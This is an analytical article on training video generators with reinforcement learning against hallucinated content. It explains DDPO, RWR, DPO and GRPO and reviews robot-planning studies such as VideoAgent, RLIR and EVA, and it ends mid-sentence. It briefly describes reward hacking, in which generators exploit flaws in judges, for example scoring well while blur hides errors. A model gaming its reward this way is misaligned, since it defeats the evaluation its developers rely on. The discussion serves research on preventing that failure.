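# Reinforcement learning from external feedback against hallucination in generated video and other multimodal output

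## What counts as hallucination in generated video, and how feedback trains against it

A video generator is a neural network that produces a short clip from a written prompt, a still image or both. Its clips often contain things that nobody asked for or that could not happen. For example, a bottle vanishes from a table, a hand passes through a cup, or a dropped ball hangs in the air. Researchers call these errors hallucinations, a term borrowed from work on language models, which can state falsehoods fluently.

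One group of remedies trains a working generator further, using outside feedback. A person, another model, a measuring program or a simulator gives each clip a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring clips more likely. This is reinforcement learning (RL) when the generator improves by trying, receiving a score and adjusting, as game-playing programs do. Developers of language models already relied on RL, with human ratings as the score, when researchers proposed it for hallucination in video in 2024.

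### What a clip can contradict

A hallucination in generated video is content that contradicts the prompt, the first frame (if the user supplied one), the clip's own earlier frames, or the way the world works. In *ViBe*, Rawte, Jain and colleagues (2024) gave 837 photo captions to ten openly available text-to-video models and had annotators label 3,782 clips that contained hallucinations, each one or two seconds long.

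One caption asked for two road workers standing by a red light, but the clip contradicted the prompt by showing only one worker. Another caption asked for three men on a beach next to surfboards. All three appeared in the first frame, but one had vanished by the last. A clip of a train heading for a curve showed impossible motion. The track was empty for two frames, then a train appeared from nowhere, and in the final frame it stood at right angles to the rails.

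The annotators labeled each clip by its most prominent fault. They counted 1,093 clips with impossible or incompatible elements, 1,053 that left out something the prompt named, 755 with distorted bodies or objects, 519 with the wrong number of subjects and 362 with a vanishing subject. These counts probably don't show how often each fault occurs, because several models contribute exactly 70 clips to one category after another, which looks like a quota, and the models date from 2023 and 2024. People can tell the types apart fairly consistently. In a check on 100 clips, Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) ranged from 0.75 for omissions to 0.87 for impossible elements. The best classifier that Rawte and colleagues trained on the labels picked the right type out of five only 34.5% of the time.

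When a user supplies a photograph, the generator has much more to contradict. *HALLELUAI* (Sakpal, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a quality-control system from the travel company Expedia that treats the source photograph as the ground truth. The system counts any structure that isn't in the photograph as a hallucination, since a pool added to a hotel clip would mislead the customer. Its list of faults also includes objects that fuse, split, melt into the background, change identity or move without a cause. An object does not count as having disappeared if it leaves the picture because the camera panned away.

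A generated video can match its prompt by breaking the laws of physics. *Sora 2 is here* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of its video model, calls earlier generators "overoptimistic". In its example, a basketball player misses a shot and the ball teleports to the hoop, because the prompt implied that the shot would go in. A reward that checked only whether the video matched the prompt would favour that clip over one showing a realistic miss. OpenAI, which has since withdrawn Sora 2 as a product, claimed that the model followed physics better than earlier generators but called it "still imperfect".

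Hallucination is easier to identify in text about an image or video than in generated video. *Distorted or Fabricated?* (2026), a survey of models that answer questions about video, defines it as fluent, plausible text that contradicts the observable evidence in the clip. If a model writes that a man is holding a red umbrella, a reader can check the clip. A generated clip has no original to compare it with, and the prompt "a dog runs through a park" fits many different clips, some with a bench and some without.

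*VMDT* (2025), a benchmark for both video generators and models that describe video, uses one definition of hallucination for both. It separates intrinsic hallucination, where the output conflicts with the prompt, from extrinsic hallucination, where the output is nonsensical or can't be verified from the prompt. The verifiability test is of little use for generated video, because nearly everything in a picture goes beyond its prompt. If a prompt asks only for a dog, it gives no way to tell that an added bench is harmless but a fifth leg on the dog is an error. The person or model judging the clip has to know what dogs look like.

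### The 2024 proposal

*Video as the New Language for Real-World Decision Making* (Yang, Walker and colleagues, 2024), a position paper from Google DeepMind, UC Berkeley and MIT, suggested training against these errors with outside feedback. Its broader argument was that video generation could become for the physical world what language modelling is for the digital one. For robots, a video generator could produce a visual plan for an arm to follow, or replace the simulator in which a controller practises. Hallucination does more damage in these uses than in entertainment. In one of the paper's simulated robot runs, a bottle disappears, and a controller that practised in such a scene would learn from false physics.

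Yang and colleagues discuss hallucination in a single paragraph of section 5.3, where they suggest possible causes for most of the faults they list. Objects appear or disappear at random, perhaps because small objects carry less weight in the training loss than backgrounds. A cup jumps into a robot's hand without being grasped, perhaps because the training videos had too few frames per second to show the fingers closing. A generator that learns behaviour and physics together may fail to separate what an agent did from what would have happened anyway. Some requests also do not fit the scene. Given a robot hand above a table and the instruction "wash hand", one model moved the view from the table to a kitchen sink, which Yang and colleagues interpreted as an attempt to stay realistic.

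Their appendix shows the errors in all three types of generator then in use. In a Minecraft clip from an autoregressive model, which produces video piece by piece in order, a chest disappears after the player closes the inventory. In a diffusion model's clip, an orange vanishes after a robot puts it in a drawer. A masked model, which fills in missing patches, drew a cloud that ends abruptly at the edge of the original image. The errors are therefore unlikely to come from a quirk of one architecture.

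In the paragraph's last sentence, Yang and colleagues write that "reinforcement learning with external feedback can be applied to further reduce hallucination". They did not test this remedy or the suggested causes, and they specified no reward.

Whether feedback should work depends on which of those causes is responsible. Suppose the orange fills 1% of each frame. A loss that averages over pixels barely changes when the orange disappears, whereas a judge who asks "is the orange still there?" makes the whole score depend on it. Feedback therefore suits that cause well, but it suits the missing frames much less. If a generator was never trained on frames of fingers closing around a cup, marking every jumping cup as wrong doesn't supply the motion that should replace the jump.

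In *Video Generation Models*, a survey of post-training (any training after the large first stage on general data), Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) make a similar diagnosis in general terms. The first stage trains a generator to match large amounts of noisy web video, which rarely specifies fine physical constraints. The usual correction is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is further training on chosen good examples, with no reward. SFT never checks whether the generator's own clips are correct. Training on evaluations of those clips does, but Li and colleagues warn that reliable judgements of motion over time are scarce and expensive, so developers rely on proxies and learned evaluators with biases of their own.

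### Where the feedback comes from

Feedback on generated video comes from people, from vision-language models, from measurements and from environments.

People can notice almost any kind of fault, but they are too slow to score every clip during training. Developers therefore usually collect a batch of ratings and train a reward model, a network that predicts the score a person would give. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) used a reward model trained on 176,000 human ratings of how attractive an image looks.

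A vision-language model (VLM) takes images or video along with text and answers in text. Black and colleagues used one to describe each generated image and based the reward on how closely the description matched the prompt. This required no human labelling, but the reward covers only details that the VLM can detect. Expedia's system uses a VLM to list the objects in the first frame, follow them through the clip and grade each type of hallucination from 1 to 10.

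Measurements apply a fixed rule to something in the output. Black and colleagues rewarded images for having small file sizes, which is of no practical interest but can be measured objectively. For video, a program can compute optical flow, an estimate of how far each pixel moves between two frames, and flag jitter. A reward computed this way, without a learned model of quality, is called a verifiable reward, though *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models* (2026) also counts automated evaluators as verifiable.

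Feedback can come from an environment, in which a simulated or real robot attempts the movement shown in a clip and succeeds or fails. Yang and colleagues suggested a version that uses footage of a real robot at work as feedback for the generator that simulates it.

Feedback can also be used without training the generator. When a clip fails, Expedia's system rewrites the prompt, adjusts the camera or switches to another generator, and tries again until a clip passes or the budget runs out. This leaves the generator unchanged, so the expense of retries recurs with the next customer, whereas training aims to make it a one-time expense.

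### How a generator becomes a policy

Reinforcement learning needs a policy, which is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. Most current video generators are diffusion or flow models, which start from random noise and turn it into a clip in many small steps. Black and colleagues showed how to treat those steps as decisions when generating images. The situation is the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image, and the action is the next, slightly cleaner image. The reward is zero at every step except the last, when the judge scores the finished result. The same method applies to video.

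The point of this reading is that it makes the probabilities computable. Nobody can calculate exactly how likely a diffusion model is to produce a given finished image, because countless paths lead to it. A single step is much simpler. The network predicts an average, the sampler adds a known amount of Gaussian noise, and the probability of the result follows from a textbook formula. With c for the prompt, x₀ for the finished image and x_t for the image with t steps to go, the direction in which to adjust the network is

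∇J = E[ Σ_t ∇log p(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) · r(x₀, c) ]

Denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO), introduced by Black and colleagues, generates a sample, scores it, and then raises the probability of each denoising step that produced it in proportion to the score. The method uses only the judge's score, not its inner workings, so the feedback can come from any source.

### What the training aims at

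Pursued without limit, a reward drags the generator towards whatever scores highest, including clips that exploit a flaw in the judge. Raising the reward without improving what it was meant to measure is called reward hacking. The standard precaution is a KL penalty, a cost on moving away from the starting model. Write π₀ for the starting generator and π for the trained one. The training then seeks the π that maximises

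E[r(x)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the average reward. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which takes the ratio of a clip's probability under π to its probability under π₀ and averages the logarithm of that ratio over the clips π produces. The number β sets how strongly training penalizes π for moving away from π₀.

This problem has an exact solution:

π*(x) = π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

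Here Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting the formula into the objective gives β·log Z − β·KL(π ‖ π*). Only the second term depends on π, and it is zero exactly when π equals π*, so π* maximizes the objective. Ideal training would therefore produce the starting distribution with every clip reweighted by exp(reward/β), though real training only approaches this result.

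For example, a starting model might produce clean clips 20% of the time for a given prompt. If clean clips get a reward of 1, all others get 0, and β is 0.5, training multiplies the weight of each clean clip by exp(1/0.5), or about 7.4, and leaves the others unchanged. The clean clips then have a total weight of 0.2 × 7.4 = 1.48, compared with 0.8 for the rest, so their share rises from 20% to 1.48/2.28, or about 65%.

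If only 0.1% of the clips were clean to begin with, the same reward and the same β would raise that share to about 0.7%. That is close to useless, even with a perfect judge, because feedback of this kind mostly amplifies what the model can already produce.

Lowering β to 0.1 raises the factor to about 22,000, which on paper turns the 0.1% into 96%. In practice, the generator has to produce clean clips before training can reinforce them, and at 0.1% each one takes a thousand attempts on average. A weak penalty also leaves the generator free to exploit any error in the reward. If the starting model never produces a clean clip, no value of β helps, since zero times any factor is zero. The "mostly" is there because networks generalise. Black and colleagues found that improvements on their training prompts carried over to prompts outside the training set, so practice on some prompts may improve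 a skill that is rare on others.

### Reward-weighted regression and preference pairs

Reward-weighted regression (RWR) applies the reweighting almost literally. The generator produces a batch of clips, the judge scores them, and ordinary training continues on that batch with each clip weighted by exp(reward/β). In the example above, a clean clip would count 7.4 times as much as a failure. (Black and colleagues write the weight as exp(β × reward), so their β is the inverse of the β used here.) A cruder version trains only on the clips that score above a threshold.

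RWR requires few additions to ordinary training, but its theoretical justification is weak for diffusion models. The argument for the weighting assumes that the loss equals the exact log-probability of a clip. The diffusion loss only bounds that quantity, so Black and colleagues conclude that RWR optimizes the expected reward "very approximately". In their image experiments, DDPO clearly outperformed even repeated rounds of RWR. Repeating RWR also replaces the original model with the latest one as the reference for each new round. A perfect first round raises the clean share from 20% to 65%, and a second round starting from the new model raises it to 93%, but nothing keeps the result close to the original model.

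Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the generator without reward scores, using pairs of outputs for the same prompt, one of which a judge preferred. Solving the formula for π* for the reward gives r(x) = β·log(π*(x)/π₀(x)) + β·log Z. The constant Z is the same for both outputs in a pair and cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other, so DPO can learn directly from the preference without a separate reward model. Training raises the likelihood of the preferred clip, relative to its likelihood under the starting model, above the same ratio for the rejected clip.

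Diffusion models don't provide the exact likelihood that DPO normally uses. *Integrating Reinforcement Learning with Visual Generative Models* (Liang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of DPO for these models that compares the denoising network's outputs with those of a frozen reference copy. Roughly, training should make the network better than the copy at removing noise, with a larger improvement on the preferred clip than on the rejected one.

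DPO takes little compute because it can train on a fixed set of preference pairs. But a preference only ranks one clip against the other, so training can reinforce a hallucination that both clips share. If a ball floats in both clips and the one with nicer lighting is preferred, training makes that clip more likely, including its floating ball.

### GRPO and the need for randomness

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) also compares outputs for one prompt, but it uses fresh samples and actual rewards. The generator produces a group of clips, and each clip's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one clean clip earns 1 and three failed clips earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433, so the clean clip gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each failed clip gets about −0.58. The update raises the probability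 of every denoising step that led to the clean clip and lowers it for the steps that led to the failed ones. A cap limits the size of each round of updates.

When all four clips in a group score the same, whether they are all flawless or all absurd, every advantage is zero and the group does not update the generator. If 20% of clips are clean, about 41% of groups have uniform scores, and if only 0.1% are clean, 99.6% do. In practice, the limit on amplification means that computing time is spent on groups that produce no update.

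GRPO was developed for language models, which sample each word from a probability distribution. But the usual sampler for flow models follows the equation dx = v dt, where v is the velocity that the network predicts, so the same starting noise always produces the same output. GRPO learns by trial and error, so it needs outputs that differ. Its update also needs a probability for each step, and a step with only one possible outcome doesn't provide a usable one.

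Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, solved this by swapping the sampler for a random one during training:

dx = [v − (σ²/2) · ∇log p(x)] dt + σ dw

The last term is fresh noise of strength σ, which alone would scatter the samples. The new term in the brackets offsets this by pulling each sample back towards the region where half-finished outputs normally lie at that stage. (The minus sign produces a pull because sampling runs backwards in time, from noise to picture.) Individual paths now vary, but at every stage the samples as a whole keep the distribution that the original sampler would have given them. Each step is now Gaussian, so its probability can be computed. The KL penalty also simplifies to a scaled squared difference between the velocities that the new and old networks predict.

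Sampling takes the most compute, so Liu and colleagues used 10 denoising steps in training and the usual 40 afterwards. The training images were rough but good enough to rank. Their training method raised accuracy from 63% to 95% on an image benchmark for counting and placing objects.

*DanceGRPO* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2025) added randomness to sampling in the same way for both diffusion and flow models, and applied the method to video. All clips in a group start from the same noise, so they differ because of the randomness added during sampling. When the clips started from different noise, video training became unstable and led to reward hacking. For evaluation, Xue and colleagues switched back to a deterministic sampler.

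Xue and colleagues leave out the KL penalty by default because it made little difference in their runs. Liu and colleagues keep it because, when they trained on human preferences without it, the variety of images collapsed. With β at zero, the reweighting formula no longer applies. The ideal policy then produces only top-scoring clips, and only small updates and the decision to stop training keep the generator near its starting point.

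Both methods give every denoising step the same advantage. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) points out that this is a blunt way to assign credit, because early steps fix the overall structure and late steps refine detail. The error that makes a train appear on an empty track probably arises at a different stage from the one that blurs a number plate. The survey counts more than 200 papers in this line of work since mid-2025. Several of them assign credit by branching. The sampler completes one half-finished output in several ways and compares the scores, so any difference must come from the steps after the split. One such method, TreeGRPO, trained 2.4 times faster.

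### Reward gradients, and what counts as reinforcement learning

A score measures how good a clip is but doesn't show what would improve it. If the judge is a neural network, training can use the reward gradient, the direction in which each pixel would have to change to raise the score. This gradient is passed back through the generated output to update the generator's weights. ReFL is the best-known method of this type.

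A gradient carries much more information than one number per clip, but it has to come from a differentiable judge, such as a reward model or a VLM. Human ratings, the outcome of a robot's attempt at a task, and programs that count objects by a hard rule don't provide one. According to Xue and colleagues, ReFL, which trains on these gradients, also uses graphics memory inefficiently on video and takes considerable engineering to run.

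In the strict sense, reinforcement learning means that a model acts, receives a reward and updates on it without access to the judge's internals. DDPO and GRPO meet this definition. Xue and colleagues classify DPO and ReFL as not RL-based, since DPO in its basic form fits a fixed set of comparisons and ReFL differentiates through the judge. RWR is a borderline case: Black and colleagues regard repeated rounds of sampling and training as online reinforcement learning, while a single filtered round is hard to distinguish from supervised fine-tuning. Much of the literature uses the term more loosely, and Liang and colleagues group DPO and GRPO under "RL-style" post-training.

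Whether a method counts as reinforcement learning is a poor guide to its results. Xue and colleagues used four methods to train the same image model, Stable Diffusion v1.4, towards the same learned measure of human preference. The score rose from 0.239 to 0.241 with DPO, 0.297 with DDPO, 0.357 with ReFL and 0.365 with their own GRPO variant. ReFL scored well above DDPO even though only DDPO is reinforcement learning. The developers ran these comparisons themselves, on still images, and evaluated the models with the same score they trained on. The results therefore show how much each method raises a reward, not how many hallucinations it removes.

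## Robot video plans tested in a simulator

Eight months after Yang and colleagues proposed outside feedback as a remedy for hallucination, Sherry Yang and a different group of co-authors tried it on robot videos. *VideoAgent* (Soni, Venkataraman and colleagues, 2024) uses generated videos as plans for a robot arm. Given a picture of the scene and an instruction such as closing a faucet, the generator produces a short video of the arm doing the job, and a program turns the video into motor commands. If the faucet handle drifts or vanishes in the video, the arm is likely to miss it. The simulator records whether the task succeeded, which gives a measure of the video that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of how it looks.

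### How VideoAgent refines a plan

The generator is a diffusion model with the same design as the baseline system, AVDC. In both systems, a program uses optical flow to infer how the arm and the object move relative to each other, then derives the commands from that motion.

VideoAgent adds a refinement step. One could generate many separate clips and hope that one is free of errors, but a flawed plan often gets part of the task right. VideoAgent therefore feeds the finished clip back into the generator as an extra input and produces a new version. To learn this, the generator first makes its own clip x̂ for a task that has a recorded demonstration. It then receives x̂ together with a noisy copy x_t of the demonstration, and has to predict the clean demonstration x₀. The loss is

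‖f(x̂, x_t, t) − x₀‖² + μ · ‖f(x̂₁, x_t, t) − f(x̂₂, x_t, t)‖²

If a colander disappears in x̂ but stays on the table in the demonstration, the network lowers the left-hand term by putting the colander back. The right-hand term, weighted by μ, penalizes the network for producing different results from two successive versions of the clip, x̂₁ and x̂₂. Neither term contains a reward, so this is supervised learning that uses the generator's own mistakes as input.

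When the system is in use, a VLM (GPT-4 Turbo) receives seven frames of each version and outputs "Accept" or "Reject". The first accepted version goes to the robot. In two variants, Soni and colleagues also trained the refinement step on the VLM's feedback, either its verdict or a sentence of advice no longer than 20 words.

The system learns from the simulator's feedback through what the paper calls online fine-tuning. It executes its plans, keeps 15 successful runs for each task, trains on them and repeats the process. This is filtering followed by fine-tuning, a crude form of reward-weighted regression. It discards failed runs, whereas GRPO would use them to make similar failures less likely. Soni and colleagues leave online reinforcement learning to later work.

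Under the formula, the new training set stores the generated video, not the simulator's recording of what the arm did. If a plan contains an error that doesn't make the run fail, the error enters the training data as part of a good example.

### How often the plans worked

Meta-World is a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Soni and colleagues used 11 of them, with three camera positions and 25 random starting arrangements per position, for a total of 75 runs per task and 825 per system. In iTHOR, a simulated house, an agent must find an object in one of four rooms. The table gives their results and the standard error of each difference, calculated for this report from the number of runs. A difference of less than about two standard errors could easily be due to chance.

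| Comparison | Runs or clips per system | Result | Difference in points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World: baseline, then refinement | 825 | 19.6% → 22.3% | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| Meta-World: baseline, then refinement trained with the VLM's verdict | 825 | 19.6% → 23.8% | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| Meta-World: baseline, then refinement trained with the VLM's advice | 825 | 19.6% → 26.6% | 7.0 | 2.1 |
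| Meta-World with replanning: baseline, then full system | 825 | 43.1% → 53.7% | 10.6 | 2.4 |
| iTHOR: baseline, then refinement | 240 | 31.3% → 34.2% | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| Real-robot clips that people accepted | 50 | 42% → 64% | 22 | 9.7 |

These errors cover only the luck of individual runs. Training the same system twice would add variation of its own.

Refinement alone doesn't clearly beat the baseline. Its whole gain on Meta-World comes from one task, closing a faucet, where successes rose from 9 to 35 out of 75. That increase is far too large to be chance, but the average success rate on the other ten tasks fell from 20.4% to 19.9%, including a drop from 21.3% to 13.3% on lifting a basketball over a hoop. Refinement therefore probably corrected something particular to the faucet videos, and the evidence that it reduces hallucination in general is weak. The variant trained on advice did better,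 scoring more than three standard errors above the baseline, while the variant trained on verdicts is a borderline case.

Replanning made the largest difference. When the arm stalls, the system generates a new plan from the current view, which discards any hallucinated content in the old plan. Replanning alone raised the baseline from 19.6% to 43.1% without any training. The full system, which adds refinement and online fine-tuning, gained another 10.6 points, well beyond sampling noise.

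It's less clear that feedback caused the 10.6-point gain. The generator started with 15 demonstration videos per task, and each online round added 15 successful runs, so two rounds tripled its training data. Another 30 demonstrations might have helped as much, although someone would have had to record them. The gains also stopped quickly. Success at opening a door rose from 40.0% to 48.0% after the first round and 58.7% after the second, but the third round didn't change it.

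In iTHOR, refinement succeeded in 82 of 240 runs, against 75 for the baseline. For BridgeData V2, a collection of recorded videos of real robots manipulating objects, people accepted 32 of 50 refined clips and 21 of 50 from the baseline. This improvement is probably real, but its true size could be anywhere from about 3 to 41 percentage points. Nobody ran these plans on a robot. On a four-point scale, the raters' score for agreement with physical laws and facts rose only slightly, from 3.22 to 3.30, while the score for matching the instruction rose from 2.66 to 3.04.

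### A strict judge and a lenient one

Since the VLM selects which plan the robot carries out, Soni and colleagues compared its judgments with human labels on 36 generated videos. With the original prompt, its judgments matched the labels 69% of the time. Its precision, the share of accepted videos that people had labeled good, was 0.65, and its recall, the share of good videos that it accepted, was 0.89. When they changed the prompt to say that accepting a bad video was worse than rejecting a good one, precision rose to 0.92, recall fell to 0.58, and agreement with the labels rose to 75%.

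These rates correspond to 19 good videos and 17 bad ones. The lenient prompt accepted 17 of the good and 9 of the bad, and the strict prompt accepted 11 of the good and 1 of the bad.

A wrong acceptance is worse than a wrong rejection, because refinement stops and the arm carries out a bad plan. After a wrong rejection, the system just makes another version, which takes about ten seconds. If every new version had the same chance of being good as those 36 videos, the lenient judge would stop after 1.4 versions on average and choose a bad plan 35% of the time. The strict judge would need three versions on average but choose a bad plan only 8% of the time. These estimates are rough because real versions build on each other. Soni and colleagues used the strict prompt in their main experiments. Their sample is small, though, and one wrong acceptance in 17 is compatible with a true rate above 25%.

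Some of the errors came from cropping the third camera view, which often left most of the arm outside the frame. Without that view, accuracy rose to 79%.

### What a successful run can reveal

In a harder test of the loop, *Self-Improving Loops for Visual Robotic Planning* (Luo, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained a video planner on eight Meta-World tasks and let it practise on 12 it had never seen, with 30 attempts per task in each round. Average success rose from 14.7% to 44.2% in four rounds. The training data was footage of successful runs recorded in the environment, so it contained no hallucinated frames. When a VLM, rather than the simulator, judged which runs had succeeded, the average still rose from 17.0% to 38.4%. A reinforcement-learning method that tuned a policy without video plans fell from 9.4% to 7.7%. Luo and colleagues also updated the program that turns video into actions,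 so better videos may explain only part of the gain.

Any single failure is ambiguous in the same way, since either the video or the decoder that converted it into actions may have been at fault. *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (2026) assumes an expert video planner, attributes failures entirely to the decoder, and uses the recorded runs to train only that model.

Execution works well for exposing errors that change what the robot does. If a gripper passes through a cup in the video, the simulated gripper can't do the same, and the run will probably fail. But a lamp that vanishes from the background may not affect the arm's movement, in which case the run can still count as a success. An impossible plan can also succeed by accident. And since each run returns only success or failure, the generator gets no information about which frame was wrong.

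Success signals are easy to get in a simulator because the program can reset the scene at once and detect whether a door is open. With a physical robot, somebody has to put the objects back, watch for accidents and judge the result. At VideoAgent's success rates, a robot would need about 1,800 attempts to succeed fifteen times on each of the ten Meta-World tasks that the refined planner solved at least once. More than 1,100 of those attempts would go to a single task, fitting a ring onto a peg. The planner failed all 75 attempts at the eleventh task, using a hammer, so it would have had no successes to learn from. Soni and colleagues skipped online training even in a simulator, iTHOR, because it required too much computation. Luo and colleagues did run their loop on a real arm, but only for two tasks, pushing a coloured object and opening a coloured drawer.

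Most generated video, such as a clip of a dog in a park, has no motor commands to execute and no task to complete.

### Recovering the actions from the video

Some of this cost disappears if a program can check the movement in a video without carrying it out. An inverse dynamics model is a network that looks at neighbouring frames and infers the action that led from one to the next. Ye, He and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Inverse Rewards for World Model Post-training*, used one to train world models, which are video generators that respond to commands. Theirs simulate the game Minecraft. The generator receives a first frame and 15 keyboard and mouse actions a₁ to a₁₅, and produces the frames that should follow. The inverse dynamics model then infers actions â₁ to â₁₅ from the generated frames, and the reward is the share that match:

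R = (1/n) · Σᵢ 1[âᵢ = aᵢ]

Here n is the number of actions, and the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. GRPO then trains the video model to raise this score. The method, RLIR for short, assumes that many different videos can correctly show a player walking forward, but that the walking should be recognizable in all of them. Visual faults can also lower the score. When Ye and colleagues retouched the cracks on a tree trunk that a player was chopping, the inverse dynamics model inferred "attack" and "back" together instead of "attack" alone.

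The researchers tested five models of two types and used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, to measure how well the inferred actions matched the commands. After training, the score rose from 0.70 to 0.81 for a 700-million-parameter model that generates video piece by piece, and from 0.77 to 0.83 for a diffusion model of similar size. Real gameplay scores only 0.87 because the inverse dynamics model makes mistakes even on genuine footage, so training closed about 60% of the gap to real gameplay in both cases.

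Alternative rewards did much worse on the 700-million-parameter model. A reward model trained on human preferences brought it to 0.73, and a reward for matching the real footage pixel by pixel brought it to 0.71. The pixel reward also led the generators to darken their videos, because part of the training footage was dark.

However, an inverse dynamics model supplied both the reward and the F1 score, which favours RLIR in this comparison. Measures that don't depend on that model improved too, but less. Fréchet video distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real video (lower is better), fell from 231 to 207 for the first model and from 184 to 180 for the diffusion model. Human raters preferred the trained versions in a test with ten videos for each type of model. These results don't show that RLIR removes errors unrelated to the player's actions. For example, the reward could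 remain perfect if a distant cow vanished while the player walked forward correctly.

RLIR requires a list of the actions the video was supposed to show, which a robot planner that starts from a written instruction doesn't have. *EVA* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore checks only whether the motion recovered from the video is physically reasonable for the robot. An inverse dynamics model infers the robot's joint positions, and the reward is lower when the motion is jerky or exceeds the robot's limits on speed and acceleration. An arm that bends like rubber or jumps between frames tends to produce erratic joint positions, which lower the reward.

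In human ratings of 210 plans, the share with a sound, continuous arm rose from 70.5% to 91.4%. The share with believable contact between arm and objects rose only from 83.3% to 86.2%, which is within sampling noise. This difference is expected, because a gripper can move smoothly and still pass through a cup. Across 21 simulated tasks with 50 runs each, execution success rose from 45.8% to 52.3%, a gain of about three standard errors. With a second decoder that was not used in training, success rose by nearly as much, from 43.5% to 49.7%, so the gain was not just the result of the generator adapting to the first decoder.

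Wang and colleagues also added the same penalties to ordinary supervised training, which reached 50.3%. Reinforcement learning still scored two points higher, but that difference is less than one standard error, so the feedback seems to matter more here than the algorithm.

One drawback of inverse dynamics models is that they need training videos paired with known actions. The Minecraft model needed 2,000 hours of gameplay. For real robots, *WoW* (2025) assembled 646,000 image-action pairs across 219 tasks.

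### A judge that checks the evidence

Recovered actions can't establish whether the robot in a video followed its instruction. In *Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) went back to using a VLM to judge this, but added checks. They had first trained robot video models with GRPO on two general-purpose reward models, and found that clips could score highly even when blur or shadow hid errors, little moved, the background was simplified or the motion broke physical laws.

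In their system, a VLM first describes 32 frames without access to the instruction, so that it can't mistake what should happen for what does. It separately turns the instruction into a fixed list of requirements and compares the two. It then re-examines doubtful frames with the help of a program that tracks points through the clip and another that measures how surprising each development is. The result is three grades between 0 and 1: T for the task, P for physical plausibility and V for visual quality. A fixed formula combines them:

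R = (0.70·T + 0.20·P + 0.10·V) · (0.5 + 0.5·P)

By this formula, a clear and plausible video of a robot failing its task would get a reward of 0.30. A final rule, the failure gate, then sets the reward to zero if the evidence shows failure or if something essential can't be seen. When every clip in a group fails, they all get zero, so GRPO leaves the generator unchanged instead of reinforcing the best-looking failure.

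The formula is less strict about physics. A clear video that completes the task with a major physical defect (T = 1, P = 0.25, V = 1) scores 0.53, less than the 0.615 for a plausible partial success but more than the zero for a realistic failure. A generator could still gain reward by making the ball teleport to the hoop, unless the VLM does not count that as completing the task.

Of 60 clips that deserved no reward, the version without the gate gave a positive reward to 48 and the full version to none. With a different VLM, the gate reduced the number from 51 to 3. The full version still rewarded real progress. Of 20 clips that showed it, the number wrongly given zero reward fell from three to none with the first VLM and stayed at one with the other. But Li and colleagues had used these same clips to develop the system, and the reference labels were generated automatically rather than by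 people, so it is uncertain how well the judge works on new videos.

For training, Li and colleagues paired the judge with DynDiff-GRPO, a version of GRPO. Ordinary GRPO for video adds random noise everywhere, which varies the table and walls as well as the robot. DynDiff-GRPO estimates where the predicted frames are changing and adds more noise there, so the clips in a group differ mainly in their movement. To test whether the location of the noise mattered, they shifted the noise pattern away from the moving regions. Accuracy on a benchmark of 913 questions about robot videos was 85.6% with the correct pattern, 83.3% with the shifted one and 84.0% with evenly spread noise.

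The complete method raised accuracy on that benchmark by 0.8, 3.1 and 2.9 points for three video models. The standard error of such a difference is about 1.7 points, assuming the answers are independent, so no single gain is conclusive, though all three are positive. For the model that gained 3.1 points, 1.35 of them appeared only when the team generated its videos at a higher resolution after training. A VLM answered the benchmark's questions, and no robot carried out the plans. Li and colleagues acknowledge that such scores don't establish better robot control.

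## A vision-language model as the judge of object motion

When no robot carries out the actions in a video, the judge can assess only the video itself. *Improving Dynamic Object Interactions in Text-to-Video Generation with AI Feedback* (Furuta, Zen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a general-purpose VLM could do this. The paper appeared two months after VideoAgent and also has Sherry Yang as a co-author. The researchers trained a video generator on a VLM's verdict, trained copies of it on four scores that take less compute, and had people rate the results.

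### Five kinds of motion and five rewards

The prompts came from Something-Something-V2, a collection of short recordings of people handling everyday objects. Furuta and colleagues picked five kinds of motion that generators often get wrong: taking an object out of something, moving several objects at once, deforming cloth or paper, moving an object in a stated direction, and making something fall. Typical prompts are "moving lego away from mouse" and "pulling water bottle from left to right". Each kind had 24 training prompts and 8 test prompts, for totals of 120 and 40. Two of the test prompts, about tearing paper and pushing a calculator, also appear word for word in the training list.

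The generator was a three-billion-parameter diffusion model that started from a prompt and a first frame. Furuta and colleagues trained it from scratch on 160,000 clips from the same collection because the open models of the time produced too little good motion for feedback to reinforce. Clips from those models often looked good but hardly moved. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the Google VLM that served as judge, accepted 4.2% of the clips from VideoCrafter and 10.8% from small versions of CogVideoX and Wan 2.1. It accepted 52.7% of the clips from the new generator before any feedback.

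For each training prompt the generator made 128 clips, or 15,360 altogether, and five rewards scored them:

- CLIP measures how well an image matches a text.
- HPSv2 and PickScore are reward models that predict which generated image people would prefer.
- Optical flow measured how much the fastest-moving parts of the picture moved.
- Gemini received eight frames and the prompt, and answered "Accept" or "Reject".

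CLIP, HPSv2 and PickScore rate one frame at a time, and the training added up their scores over the clip. Every frame can look fine even if a cup disappears halfway through. Gemini's instructions did cover coherence, physics and task completion, but they were muddled. They included rejecting a clip for "the slightest errors" and, in the next sentence, not being too strict.

Furuta and colleagues combined each reward with two algorithms, RWR and DPO. Because both derive from the same KL-penalised objective, the researchers conclude that neither is better in principle. The practical versions differ, though. Their RWR weights each clip's ordinary training loss by the reward itself, without the exponential:

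r(x₀, c) · ‖ε − ε_θ‖²

Here ε is the noise added to the clip and ε_θ is the network's estimate of it. If "Accept" counts as 1 and "Reject" as 0, this amounts to fine-tuning on only the accepted clips.

DPO uses the rejected clips too. Let Δ(x) be the trained network's lead over its frozen copy at estimating the noise in clip x:

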